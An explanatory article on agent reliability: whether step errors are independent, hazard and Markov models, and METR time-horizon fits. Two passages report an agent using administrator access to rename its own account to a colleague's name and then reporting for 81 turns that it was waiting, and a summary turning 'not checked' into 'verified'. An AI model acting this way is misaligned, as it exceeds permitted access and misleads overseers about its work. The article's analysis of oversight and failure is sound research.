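# Are AI agents' errors independent from step to step, and does it matter for safety?

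## What is the independent-step assumption?

The independent-step assumption is a simplification that engineers and researchers use to predict whether an AI agent will finish a long task. It assumes that every step has the same probability of going wrong, whatever happened before, and that a single error makes the whole attempt fail. The chance of success is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps.

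An overseer who can read only part of an agent's work needs to know whether errors are spread evenly or clustered to choose which parts to read. This also matters for estimating risk. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of several safeguards gives an estimate of the chance that they all fail, but this estimate is far too low if the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

### Agents, steps and runs

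An agent here is a large language model plus the software around it, called the harness. The harness keeps track of the task and assembles the text that the model reads. Given a goal, the agent works in a loop. The model reasons about what to do and picks an action, such as a tool call that runs a command or sends a message, and the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text. Each pass through the loop is a step. A run is one attempt at the task, from first step to last, and a trajectory is the full record of a run.

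An error is a wrong step, while a failure is a run that does not do what the user asked. If an agent mistypes a command, reads the error message and types the command again, it has made an error, but the run may well succeed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Working from an administrator's account in the company chat, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. It is hard to say how many errors this run contains. Two early steps were plainly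 wrong, and the long wait followed from them, so it would be a mistake to treat the eightieth report of waiting as independent of the first.

### The formula

Write *p* for the probability that a step goes right and *N* for the number of steps. Under the independent-step assumption,

P(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᴺ.

At *p* = 0.99, the chance of success is about 90% after ten steps and drops below one half at 69 steps. At *p* = 0.95, it is about 60% after ten steps, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. To finish a hundred-step task 99% of the time, an agent needs a per-step success rate of 99.99%.

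An agent's chance of success falls to one half after roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate steps, as Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. That is about 70 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 700 at 0.1%. The chance halves again over every further stretch of the same length, so this length is the agent's half-life. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the half-life ten times longer, but success still becomes less likely as tasks get longer unless the error rate is zero.

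The formula also takes *N* as given, but *N* depends on what counts as a step, which may be a tool call or a whole exchange between agents. Wang and colleagues add that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A run may therefore be long because the task is long or because things went wrong early on.

### LeCun's argument and its afterlife

The calculation became famous as an objection to language models, before most people were thinking about agents. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He aimed it at autoregressive generation, in which a model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and takes each token as input for the next. Miranda credits LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, with the most-cited version. LeCun spelled out the formula in a series of posts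 in 2023. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") preserves the posts, along with slides for a debate at New York University on 24 March. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness listed LeCun among the speakers for "yes" in *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*

In this argument, all possible sequences of tokens form a branching tree, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability *e* of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. On this view, training can reduce *e* but not eliminate it, so the only real cure is to stop generating text one token at a time. In slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed"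 and that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign". The trade publication PPC Land reported that LeCun repeated the "doomed" line at a seminar in September 2025.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post that argues against LeCun, quotes a defender's explanation of why a model that has made an error would never recover. The explanation comes from research on learning by imitation. A language model learns from text that humans wrote. Suppose that, while annotating a chess game, it writes that a queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books do not contain mistakes of that sort, so the model has little to go on, and it continues as though the queen were gone, which takes it further from anything it has learned. This is a reasonable account of why errors might be permanent, but it is hard to reconcile with independence, because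 it implies that one mistake makes the next more likely.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun calls the independence of errors across tokens "a very strong assumption" and then concludes from it that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. The Harvard slides also cite a more formal treatment by Dziri and colleagues, *Faith and Fate* (2023), which reaches a milder conclusion. One of its propositions allows a chance of up to *c* that a step returns to the right answer after a mistake. With an error rate of *ε*, the probability of success on very long problems then tends to at most *c*/(*c* + *ε*), which is zero only if *c* is zero. For an error rate of 1% and a recovery chance of 5%, this limit is about 83%.

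Writers on agents have since applied the calculation to steps instead of tokens, usually without the caveat. In *The Delegation Cliff*, an engineer's blog post, Pan (2026) gives the standard example, in which a 95% success rate per step yields 36% over twenty steps. Pan then calls the odds at fifty steps a coin flip, but the formula gives about 8%. In an interview by Chaney (2026), *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, Suman Debnath of the computing company Crusoe says that a seven-step workflow with a 10% error rate at each step succeeds 48% of the time. The strong form also appears in the research literature. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) argues that, because success compounds geometrically and no model is perfect at every step, every model must fall below any fixed reliability target once the task is long enough.

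Other researchers use the same product as a baseline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares agents' performance with what the formula predicts if steps are independent and identical. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long workflows in which later requests to software services depend on earlier ones, multiplies an agent's success rates on each subtask alone and treats the result as a null model. The formula is useful for this purpose even if it is false, because the researchers are interested in the gap between its prediction and the outcome.

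### Three assumptions in one exponent

Miranda separates three assumptions that the formula combines: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Any one can be false while the other two hold.

A constant rate means the third step is as risky as the thirtieth. Suppose instead that a task has nineteen trivial steps and one hard step that fails 64% of the time. Its chance of success is 36%, the same as for twenty steps at 95%, yet a reviewer would treat the two tasks very differently. The null model in *APIFlow-Bench* drops the constant rate but keeps independence by multiplying the subtasks' individual rates. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly assigns a higher error rate to a small set of key tokens than to the rest.

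Steps are independent if knowing how one step went doesn't help predict how the others went. This is separate from how often steps go wrong. Suppose each of twenty steps goes right in 95% of runs. If a misread instruction spoils all twenty steps in 5% of runs and nothing else goes wrong, 95% of runs are flawless. If every run instead contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step, each step still goes right 95% of the time, but no run is flawless. The formula's 36%, which assumes independence, lies between these extremes. We can therefore infer very little about whole runs from the per-step success rate alone, without an assumption about how errors at different steps are related.

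The third assumption is that nothing gets better after an error. *p*ᴺ is the chance that every step is right, but a user wants to know the chance that the run completes its task. These are equal only if every error is fatal. One commenter on the forum post raises this objection to LeCun, arguing that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of being wrong can go down as well as up. Agents have further chances to correct mistakes because they receive error messages and test results from outside. How much this helps depends on where the agent works. An operator can reset a test database, as Wang and colleagues observe, but cannot take back a sent message.

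Miranda writes that the curve "loosens" if any of the three assumptions fails, but this is certain only for recovery. If the errors themselves don't change, being able to repair them can only raise the chance of success. Dependence can raise or lower it, as the example of twenty steps shows. Making some steps easier and others harder lowers it slightly if errors stay independent and the average success rate over the steps stays at 95%. For example, ten steps at 100% and ten at 90% give 35%, compared with 36% for twenty steps at 95%.

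### The chain rule

A more general formula does without all three assumptions. It needs one new term, the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step, provided it has not failed before. Write *h*₁ for the hazard at the first step, *h*₂ for the hazard at the second, and so on. Then

P(no failure by step *N*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … , with one factor for each of the *N* steps.

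Counting runs shows why this must be so. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail at the first step, the hazard there is 10% and 900 runs remain. If 45 of those fail at the second step, the hazard is 5% and 855 remain. If 171 of those fail at the third, the hazard is 20% and 684 remain. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.95 by 0.80 gives 0.684, the fraction of runs remaining, whatever caused the failures.

The rule doesn't require a constant hazard, and the hazards in the example differ from step to step. It doesn't require independent errors either, because each hazard is conditional on the run having survived so far and therefore reflects anything that survival reveals about the run. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it multiplies error rates for successive decisions, each conditional on the earlier decisions being correct, and it disclaims any assumption of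 independent errors. If the agent can recover from errors, "failure" in the rule has to mean the point at which the run is lost for good, which may come long after the first error or never. An error that the agent repairs in time then doesn't count as a failure.

So the multiplication itself is harmless. The independent-step assumption enters when someone equates failure with the first error and uses the same hazard for every step, often one measured by testing steps in isolation. Even correct hazards are averages over the runs still going at that step. Wang and colleagues distinguish this average from a particular run's hazard given its history. The two may differ greatly. For example, the agent waiting for Alex Turner faced a much higher hazard than a typical agent at the same step.

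The chain rule also shows that an agent can risk failure at every step without being certain to fail eventually. Suppose the hazard is one quarter at the first step, one ninth at the second, one sixteenth at the third, and so on through the squares. The chance of survival never falls below one half, however long the run. Real agents may behave very differently, but the guarantee of eventual failure in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* requires that the hazard not shrink too quickly, and whether it does needs to be measured.

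### Where dependence can arise

Within a single run, steps can depend on each other because later ones build on earlier ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after a token error, the model conditions everything it writes next on text that contains the error, a problem researchers call exposure bias. An agent can also carry a mistake forward through files, notes and messages. When one error causes others in this way, the result is a cascade. Steps can also go wrong together without one causing another, because the whole task is hard for that model. Both patterns look like a cluster of errors in the log.

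Dependence between runs matters when someone retries a task. If a run succeeds 36% of the time and three runs are independent, all three fail about 26% of the time. If the runs always turn out alike, because the model misunderstands the request in the same way each time, all three fail 64% of the time and retrying does not help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) lists consistency across runs among the properties that a single success score does not show.

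Agents working together can also fail together. One may pass a false statement to another in a message or leave it in a shared document. Agents that never communicate may still make the same mistake because they run on the same model or read the same faulty source, which engineers call common-cause failure.

The last place where independence is assumed is between an agent and its checker, which may be a person, a program or another model. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its results wrong and a checker overlooks 10% of wrong results. If the checker's oversights are unrelated to what misled the agent, 0.5% of all results are wrong and get through. But checkers often work from the agent's own information, as Wang and colleagues stress, and a summary that has changed "not checked" to "verified" will mislead both. At worst, the checker misses every error the agent makes, and the full 5% get through.

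## How do clustering, recovery and cascades change the prediction?

If each step in a twenty-step task has an independent 5% chance of error, 36% of runs will succeed. Runs could depart from this model in three simple ways. They may differ in how error-prone they are (heterogeneity), the agent may repair most of its errors (recovery), or an error may make another one likely at the next step (a cascade). The table works out each case with made-up rates. A run counts as a success if it contains no unrepaired error.

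| Model | Runs with no error | Runs that succeed | Average errors per run | Runs with five or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: 5% error rate at every step | 36% | 36% | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Heterogeneity: half the runs at 1%, half at 9% | 48% | 48% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Recovery: 5% error rate, four errors in five repaired | 36% | 82% | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Cascade: 5% error rate, but 50% straight after an error | 36% | 36% | 1.7 | 10% |

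### Runs that differ

In the heterogeneous case, runs with a 1% error rate succeed 82% of the time and those with a 9% rate succeed 15% of the time, for an average of 48%. The agent still averages one error per run, but more of the errors now fall in runs that have already failed, where another error doesn't change the outcome.

Variation in error rates across runs raises average success because success falls steeply at low error rates and flattens out as it approaches zero. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% raises success by 46 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9% lowers success by only 21. This curve is convex, and for any convex curve the average of the outcomes is at least as high as the outcome at the average (Jensen's inequality). Any spread of error rates across runs therefore makes an error-free run more likely than the formula predicts, provided that each run keeps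 its own rate throughout and the task has more than one step. The gap also widens as tasks get longer. At a hundred steps, the formula gives 0.6%, while the mixture gives 18%, nearly all of it from the low-error half of the runs.

Variation between runs raises success, but variation between the steps of a single run slightly lowers it, as in the earlier example of ten easy and ten harder steps. Risk also varies within a run in the model of Arbuzov and colleagues, where a few hard decisions account for most of it. Their model still predicts good results on long outputs, because hard decisions become rarer as the output grows.

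Heterogeneity also makes the hazard fall, even though no individual run gets safer. Among runs that are still error-free, the average chance of an error falls from 5% at the first step to 2.3% at the twentieth, because most of the error-prone runs have already had an error by then.

### Errors that get repaired

If the agent repairs four in five of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, so 82% of 20-step runs (0.99^20) end without one. The share of runs with no errors at all is still 36%. The other 46 points are runs in which the agent made at least one error and repaired every one. Recovery produces the largest change in the table, but the calculation assumes that repairs are immediate, take no extra steps and are equally likely for every error.

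Recovery also makes it harder to decide which probabilities to multiply. The chain rule still works if a step counts as failed only when the run can no longer succeed. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an observer can't tell from a step alone whether the agent can still complete the task. Estimating that is the same problem as estimating the run's chance of success.

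### Errors that breed errors

In the cascade, a step goes wrong 5% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one. The chance of an error-free run stays at 36%, because the higher rate applies only after an error has occurred. But runs with at least one error average 2.7 errors, compared with 1.6 under independence. One run in ten has five or more errors, compared with about one in 400 under independence.

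The cascade and independent errors give the same chance of a flawless run, but the difference matters to someone who has to clean up afterwards or whose task can survive a few errors. If a run succeeds with up to two errors, the success rate is 92% with independent errors, 87% with the heterogeneous mixture and 72% with the cascade. Clustering lowers success here because it moves errors from runs that could have tolerated them into runs that can't. The benefit of clustering therefore depends on the assumption that a single error is fatal.

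### A chain with two states

Recovery and cascades both fit into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The simplest version has two states, correct and wrong. Write *a* for the chance of moving from correct to wrong at each step, and *r* for the chance of moving back. Starting from correct,

P(correct after *N* steps) = *r*/(*a* + *r*) + *a*/(*a* + *r*) × (1 − *a* − *r*)ᴺ.

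If *r* is zero, this reduces to the familiar formula, (1 − *a*)ᴺ. Otherwise, as *N* grows, the second term approaches zero and the probability approaches *r*/(*a* + *r*), the limit in the proposition by Dziri and colleagues.

The cascade above is a chain of this kind, with *a* at 5% and *r* at 50%. Its long-run chance of being correct at any given step is 91%, but only 36% of its twenty-step runs are error-free. Which number predicts success depends on what "wrong" means. If a wrong step does permanent damage, a run succeeds only if it has no errors, so the chance of success is 36%. The chance is 91% if "wrong" describes the current condition of the work and later steps can correct it, because then only the final state matters.

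Miranda proposes fitting this chain as the alternative to the exponential formula, with "wrong" meaning that the output has gone off track. *MarkovScale* (2026) applies it to language models that revise an answer several times, tracking only whether each version is correct and deliberately ignoring the quality of the reasoning. Each revision moves accuracy towards *r*/(*a* + *r*), so revising helps only if accuracy starts below that level. For example, if a model spoils 10% of correct answers (*a*) and fixes 30% of wrong ones (*r*), its accuracy tends towards 75%, so revision makes it worse if it starts at 80%.

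### Clean, contaminated and failed

A two-state model can't represent an error that does its damage later. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a chain with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, fails permanently with probability *b*, or stays contaminated. The agent that renamed its own account and then waited 81 turns for an answer spent nearly all of its run in the contaminated state.

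With *q* at 3% and *b* at 5%, an agent that never recovers has about a 0.1 chance of completing 100 steps without failing. Raising *r* to 0.25 increases that chance to about 0.6. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*), which is 1 when *r* is zero and one sixth when *r* is 0.25. With *r* at 0.25, the 3% chance of contamination at each step therefore becomes a 0.5% chance of contamination that leads to failure, and 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.6. An agent that never recovered would have to cut its contamination rate from 3% to about 0.6% to do as well.

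Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on the recovery rate. This holds for the first improvements in recovery, but the same arithmetic suggests that later ones help less. Doubling *r* again, to 0.5, only reduces the fatal share from one in six to one in eleven, whereas halving *q* always roughly halves the rate of fatal contamination. The parameters are illustrative, not estimates from real runs. *r* also combines two abilities, since an agent usually has to notice an error before it can repair it.

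In the model, an overseer also learns little from the fact that a run hasn't failed yet. Without recovery, more than half of the runs still going at step 100 are contaminated, compared with about one in ten when *r* is 0.25.

### Does positive correlation help or hurt?

Papers disagree about whether positively correlated errors make agents more or less likely to complete long tasks than multiplication predicts. Errors are positively correlated when a run with an error at one step is more likely to have errors at others. *APIFlow-Bench* gives correlated competence within a session as one reason why agents complete long chains more often than predicted, while *Beyond pass@1* argues that positive correlation makes success on long tasks much less likely. The papers differ largely because they hold different things fixed.

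Suppose first that we hold the average error rate fixed. Lin and colleagues give the simplest example, an agent with two steps that both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplication predicts 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. In general, for two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

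The second term is positive whenever *ρ* is positive, so positive correlation raises the chance of an error-free run.

For longer runs, Lin and colleagues compare two success rates at each step. One is the rate across all runs, *p*. The other is the rate among runs with no error so far, *q* (not the contamination rate above). The chain rule multiplies the *q*s, but people who multiply per-step success rates usually have the *p*s. If *R* is the share of runs with no error so far, and *ρ* is now the correlation between having no error so far and succeeding at this step, then

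*q* − *p* = *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √((1 − *R*)/*R*).

The last factor grows as error-free runs become rare, so even a weak correlation matters late in a long task. At the twentieth step of the cascade, 91% of all runs get the step right, compared with 95% of runs with no errors so far. A correlation of only 0.11 accounts for this gap. Multiplying together each step's success rate among all runs predicts that 16% of runs will be error-free, but 36% are.

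The cascade's average error rate is above 5% because each error makes another more likely. For the average to be 5% with the rate after an error still at 50%, the rate after a correct step would have to fall to about 2.8%. Then 57% of runs would be error-free, compared with 36% under independence.

If the error rate rises during a task, the chance of success is lower than the starting rate alone would predict. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied language models on puzzles that require them to keep exact track of a changing state without tools. They model the chance of an error as rising with every step, even if all earlier steps were correct, because the language model's attention to its earlier reasoning becomes less precise as the reasoning grows. They estimate an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step. With a starting error rate of 5%, this increase lowers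 the chance of success over twenty steps from 36% to 29%.

That drop comes from additional errors, not from clustering. The average error rate in the example is about 6%, and twenty independent steps at that rate would also give a 29% chance of an error-free run. Guo and colleagues found that an error makes another more likely at the next step, but their bound on the chance of an error-free run uses only the error rates when all earlier steps were correct. They caution that they inferred these rates from overall accuracy at different depths and didn't measure them directly.

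*Beyond pass@1* mixes the two cases. Its derivation keeps the error rate at *ε* for each of *T* steps, adds a positive correlation *ρ*, and correctly finds that the number of errors per run varies more. It then concludes that the chance of an error-free run is at most exp(−*εT* − *ρε*²*T*(*T* − 1)/2), which shrinks as *ρ* grows. The coin example contradicts this. With two steps, an error rate of one half and a *ρ* of 1, the bound is 29%, but the true chance is 50%. The derivation mistakes greater variability for more errors. If the average number of errors per run stays the same, concentrating them in fewer runs leaves more runs with none.

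Based on this mistake, *Beyond pass@1* advises that training should prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. At the same average error rate, spreading errors out would leave fewer runs error-free. Preventing cascades is still worthwhile because it removes the follow-on errors and so lowers the average. The benchmark's finding that success declines faster than the formula predicts may also be correct, but rising error rates or harder steps in the longer tasks would explain it better than correlation does.

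### What data would tell the models apart?

All of these models can produce the same success rate. A 48% success rate on twenty-step tasks could come from the half-and-half mixture above, from independent steps with a 3.6% error rate, or from a 5% error rate with 28% of errors repaired. It could also come from a cascade with an initial error rate of 3.6% per step, if any error makes the task fail.

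Testing at several lengths can help distinguish some of these cases from independent errors. At forty steps, the mixture succeeds 35% of the time, while independent steps with a 3.6% error rate succeed 23% of the time. But the versions with repair and with cascades also succeed 23% of the time, and they match independence at every other length. Even the mixture can't be reliably identified this way, because success would fall just as slowly if later steps were easier than earlier ones.

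*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps in agents' logs into a small number of states, counts how often each state follows each other state, and fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure. One test of the fit checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next, which it shouldn't if the chain is right. Another compares the predicted and observed times to success. On seven controlled sets of runs, using half of each set to fit the chain and half to test it, the predicted chance of success by a given step was off by at most about five percentage points. The tests did not include raw logs from widely used agent benchmarks, so it is less clear how well such a chain describes ordinary agent runs.

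Pooling runs in this way can make heterogeneity look like a cascade. In the half-and-half mixture, no error affects any other, but a step goes wrong 8.2% of the time after an error and 4.8% of the time after a correct step, because a run that has just produced an error is probably one of the error-prone ones. Looking further back could in principle distinguish the two. After two errors in a row, the mixture's error rate rises to 8.9%, while in a true one-step cascade the rate would be the same after two errors as after one. But detecting the difference between 8.2% and 8.9% takes a great many logs.

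Economists face the same problem. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) starts from the observation that people who have experienced an event, such as an accident or unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. With unemployment, this may be because losing a job damages someone's prospects, or because some people had worse prospects all along. Statisticians similarly distinguish true contagion, in which one event brings about others, from apparent contagion, in which some members of a population are more prone to the event. Long's *Derivation of the negative binomial distribution from the compound Poisson process* notes that the two can produce the same distribution. So counting the errors in each run may not be enough to distinguish them, however many runs there are.

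Repeating the same task with the same model removes much of the heterogeneity. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, and treats the differences between a model's attempts at the same task as a natural experiment. Task difficulty and model ability are the same across those attempts, so they can't explain why one succeeded and another failed. But attempts can still differ in ways that don't appear in a log. For example, one attempt may start from a bad plan that causes errors at steps five and twelve, without the error at step five causing the one at step twelve.

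To distinguish that case from a cascade, a researcher has to take runs that have gone the same way so far, plant an error in a random half of them and compare what follows. Measuring recovery requires a record of what happened to each error as well as the final result, because when a run succeeds despite an error, the agent may have fixed the error or may never have needed that step.

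## Does the risk of failure stay constant as tasks get longer?

If every step is equally risky and longer tasks have proportionally more steps, an agent's chance of success should halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The best-known data on this come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's data, success falls more slowly than that on long tasks, and agents fail short tasks more often than a constant risk would predict. It is much less clear whether we can infer anything from this about what happens within a run.

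### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives agents a suite of software tasks and measures how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. Typically, about four engineers attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses a version of the suite with 228 tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours. For 29% of these tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

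METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the fitted chance of success is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

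In METR's first results, from March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the record had been doubling every seven months. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

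*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which matters more for the horizons than for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

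Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Faisal cites an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam that the 80% horizons on real work are about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used the simplest model in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, to explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In this model, an agent has the same hazard (its risk of failing if it hasn't failed yet) in every minute of a task, where minutes are the time a human would need. Its 50% horizon is then its half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. This is the independent-step formula with human minutes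 in place of steps.

Ord gave several reasons for treating a constant hazard as the default. It needs only one number per agent, while METR's curve needs two, and both fitted about equally well when Ord drew them over METR's charts. A constant hazard would also arise naturally if a long task were a series of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. The prediction doesn't depend on how the task is divided, since one 60-minute task carries the same total risk as six 10-minute tasks. Any other curve implies that the hazard changes systematically with task length, and Ord thought the data were too weak to support that.

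If the risk of failure stays constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. If the risk were constant, that would also be indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

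Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the mismatch may arise because the human curve pools people of different ability.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

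Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalization of the constant-hazard model that adds a shape parameter, *κ*. When *κ* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises when *κ* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when *κ* is below 1, as a child's risk of death does after infancy. At *κ* = 0.6, the hazard per minute drops by about 60% each time the task length grows tenfold.

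Hamilton found a shape parameter *κ* below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for humans. More capable models had much lower hazards overall, but *κ* had no clear relationship with model size. This suggests that progress has made agents less likely to fail at any task length without changing how quickly the risk falls as a task goes on. Hamilton cautions that the fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost all but the shortest tasks.

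Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve's better fit alone would have proved little, because it includes the constant hazard as a special case and so can always fit at least as well. Ord put most values of *κ* near 0.6, with little change over the years. Claude Opus 4.5 remained a puzzle. It had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like *κ* would produce. Yet its estimated *κ* was similar to other agents', while the overall scale of its hazard resembled that of humans.

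Cutting the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by that same factor only if the hazard is constant. The web version of Ord's first essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), incorrectly states that this holds whatever the curve. At *κ* = 0.6, halving the hazard everywhere makes every horizon 3.2 times as long, because the agent also benefits from the lower hazard later in the task. Doubling the horizons takes a cut of only 34%.

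### Three curves and the 99% horizon

The table gives the three formulas and applies them to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. In the formulas, *T* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task. METR uses the log-logistic curve, and *β* sets how steeply it falls. Here *β* is 0.734, which gives the curve the same 80% horizon as the Weibull.

| Curve | Chance of success | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 40 hours |
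|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 0.5^(*t*/*T*) | 3 h 13 min | 9 min | 6% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*κ*) | 1 h 31 min | 31 s | 20% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.734 | 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*) | 1 h 31 min | 69 s | 27% |

For the exponential, 40 hours is four half-lives, so the success rate is one half to the fourth power, or 6%. For the Weibull, the exponent is 4 to the power of 0.6, or about 2.3, so the success rate is one half to the power of 2.3, or 20%. The falling hazard therefore gives a higher success rate than the exponential on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. The 99% horizon is the task length *t* at which the chance of success is 0.99. For the exponential, this is *T* × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), which is 0.0145 × 10 hours, or about 9 minutes. The Weibull formula first raises 0.0145 to the power of 1/0.6, which gives 31 seconds.

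This difference also affects how soon we should expect reliable agents. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months under a constant hazard, or about three years at *κ* = 0.6.

The data don't clearly favour either the Weibull or the log-logistic. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic for seven others, with a slight overall advantage for METR's. METR (2026) compared about a dozen curves by how well each predicted an agent's results on task families left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as most versions of the logistic curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models did best, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in shape between models is noise.

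Even so, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic's. The gap in the table is only about twofold because those two curves agree at both 50% and 80%, so a twentyfold gap means the fitted curves must also differ in steepness. That steepness is uncertain. METR's fit for Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Extending that log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give about ten minutes. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

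More data of the right kind would be difficult to collect. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference between the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### Does a falling hazard mean that agents correct themselves?

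Hamilton finds the low values of *κ* reassuring. On this reading, agents get better as they work by overcoming problems, rather than accumulating errors, and humans, whose *κ* is lower, are even better at correcting errors. If this is right, the third assumption in the independent-step formula, that no error is repaired, is wrong.

METR's data can't directly show whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because they record only whether each run passed at the end, whereas a medical survival study records when each patient died. The "hazard at minute 60" comes from comparing success rates on separate tasks of slightly different lengths. A falling hazard therefore means that success drops off more slowly from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks than results on short tasks would suggest, not that an agent is less likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task than in the first.

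Human minutes are also not the same as steps. Suppose a task that takes a human ten times as long takes an agent only four times as many steps. If that ratio holds at every length, a constant chance of an independent, unrepairable error at each step produces a Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.6. The independent-step assumption could then be true even though the hazard per human minute falls.

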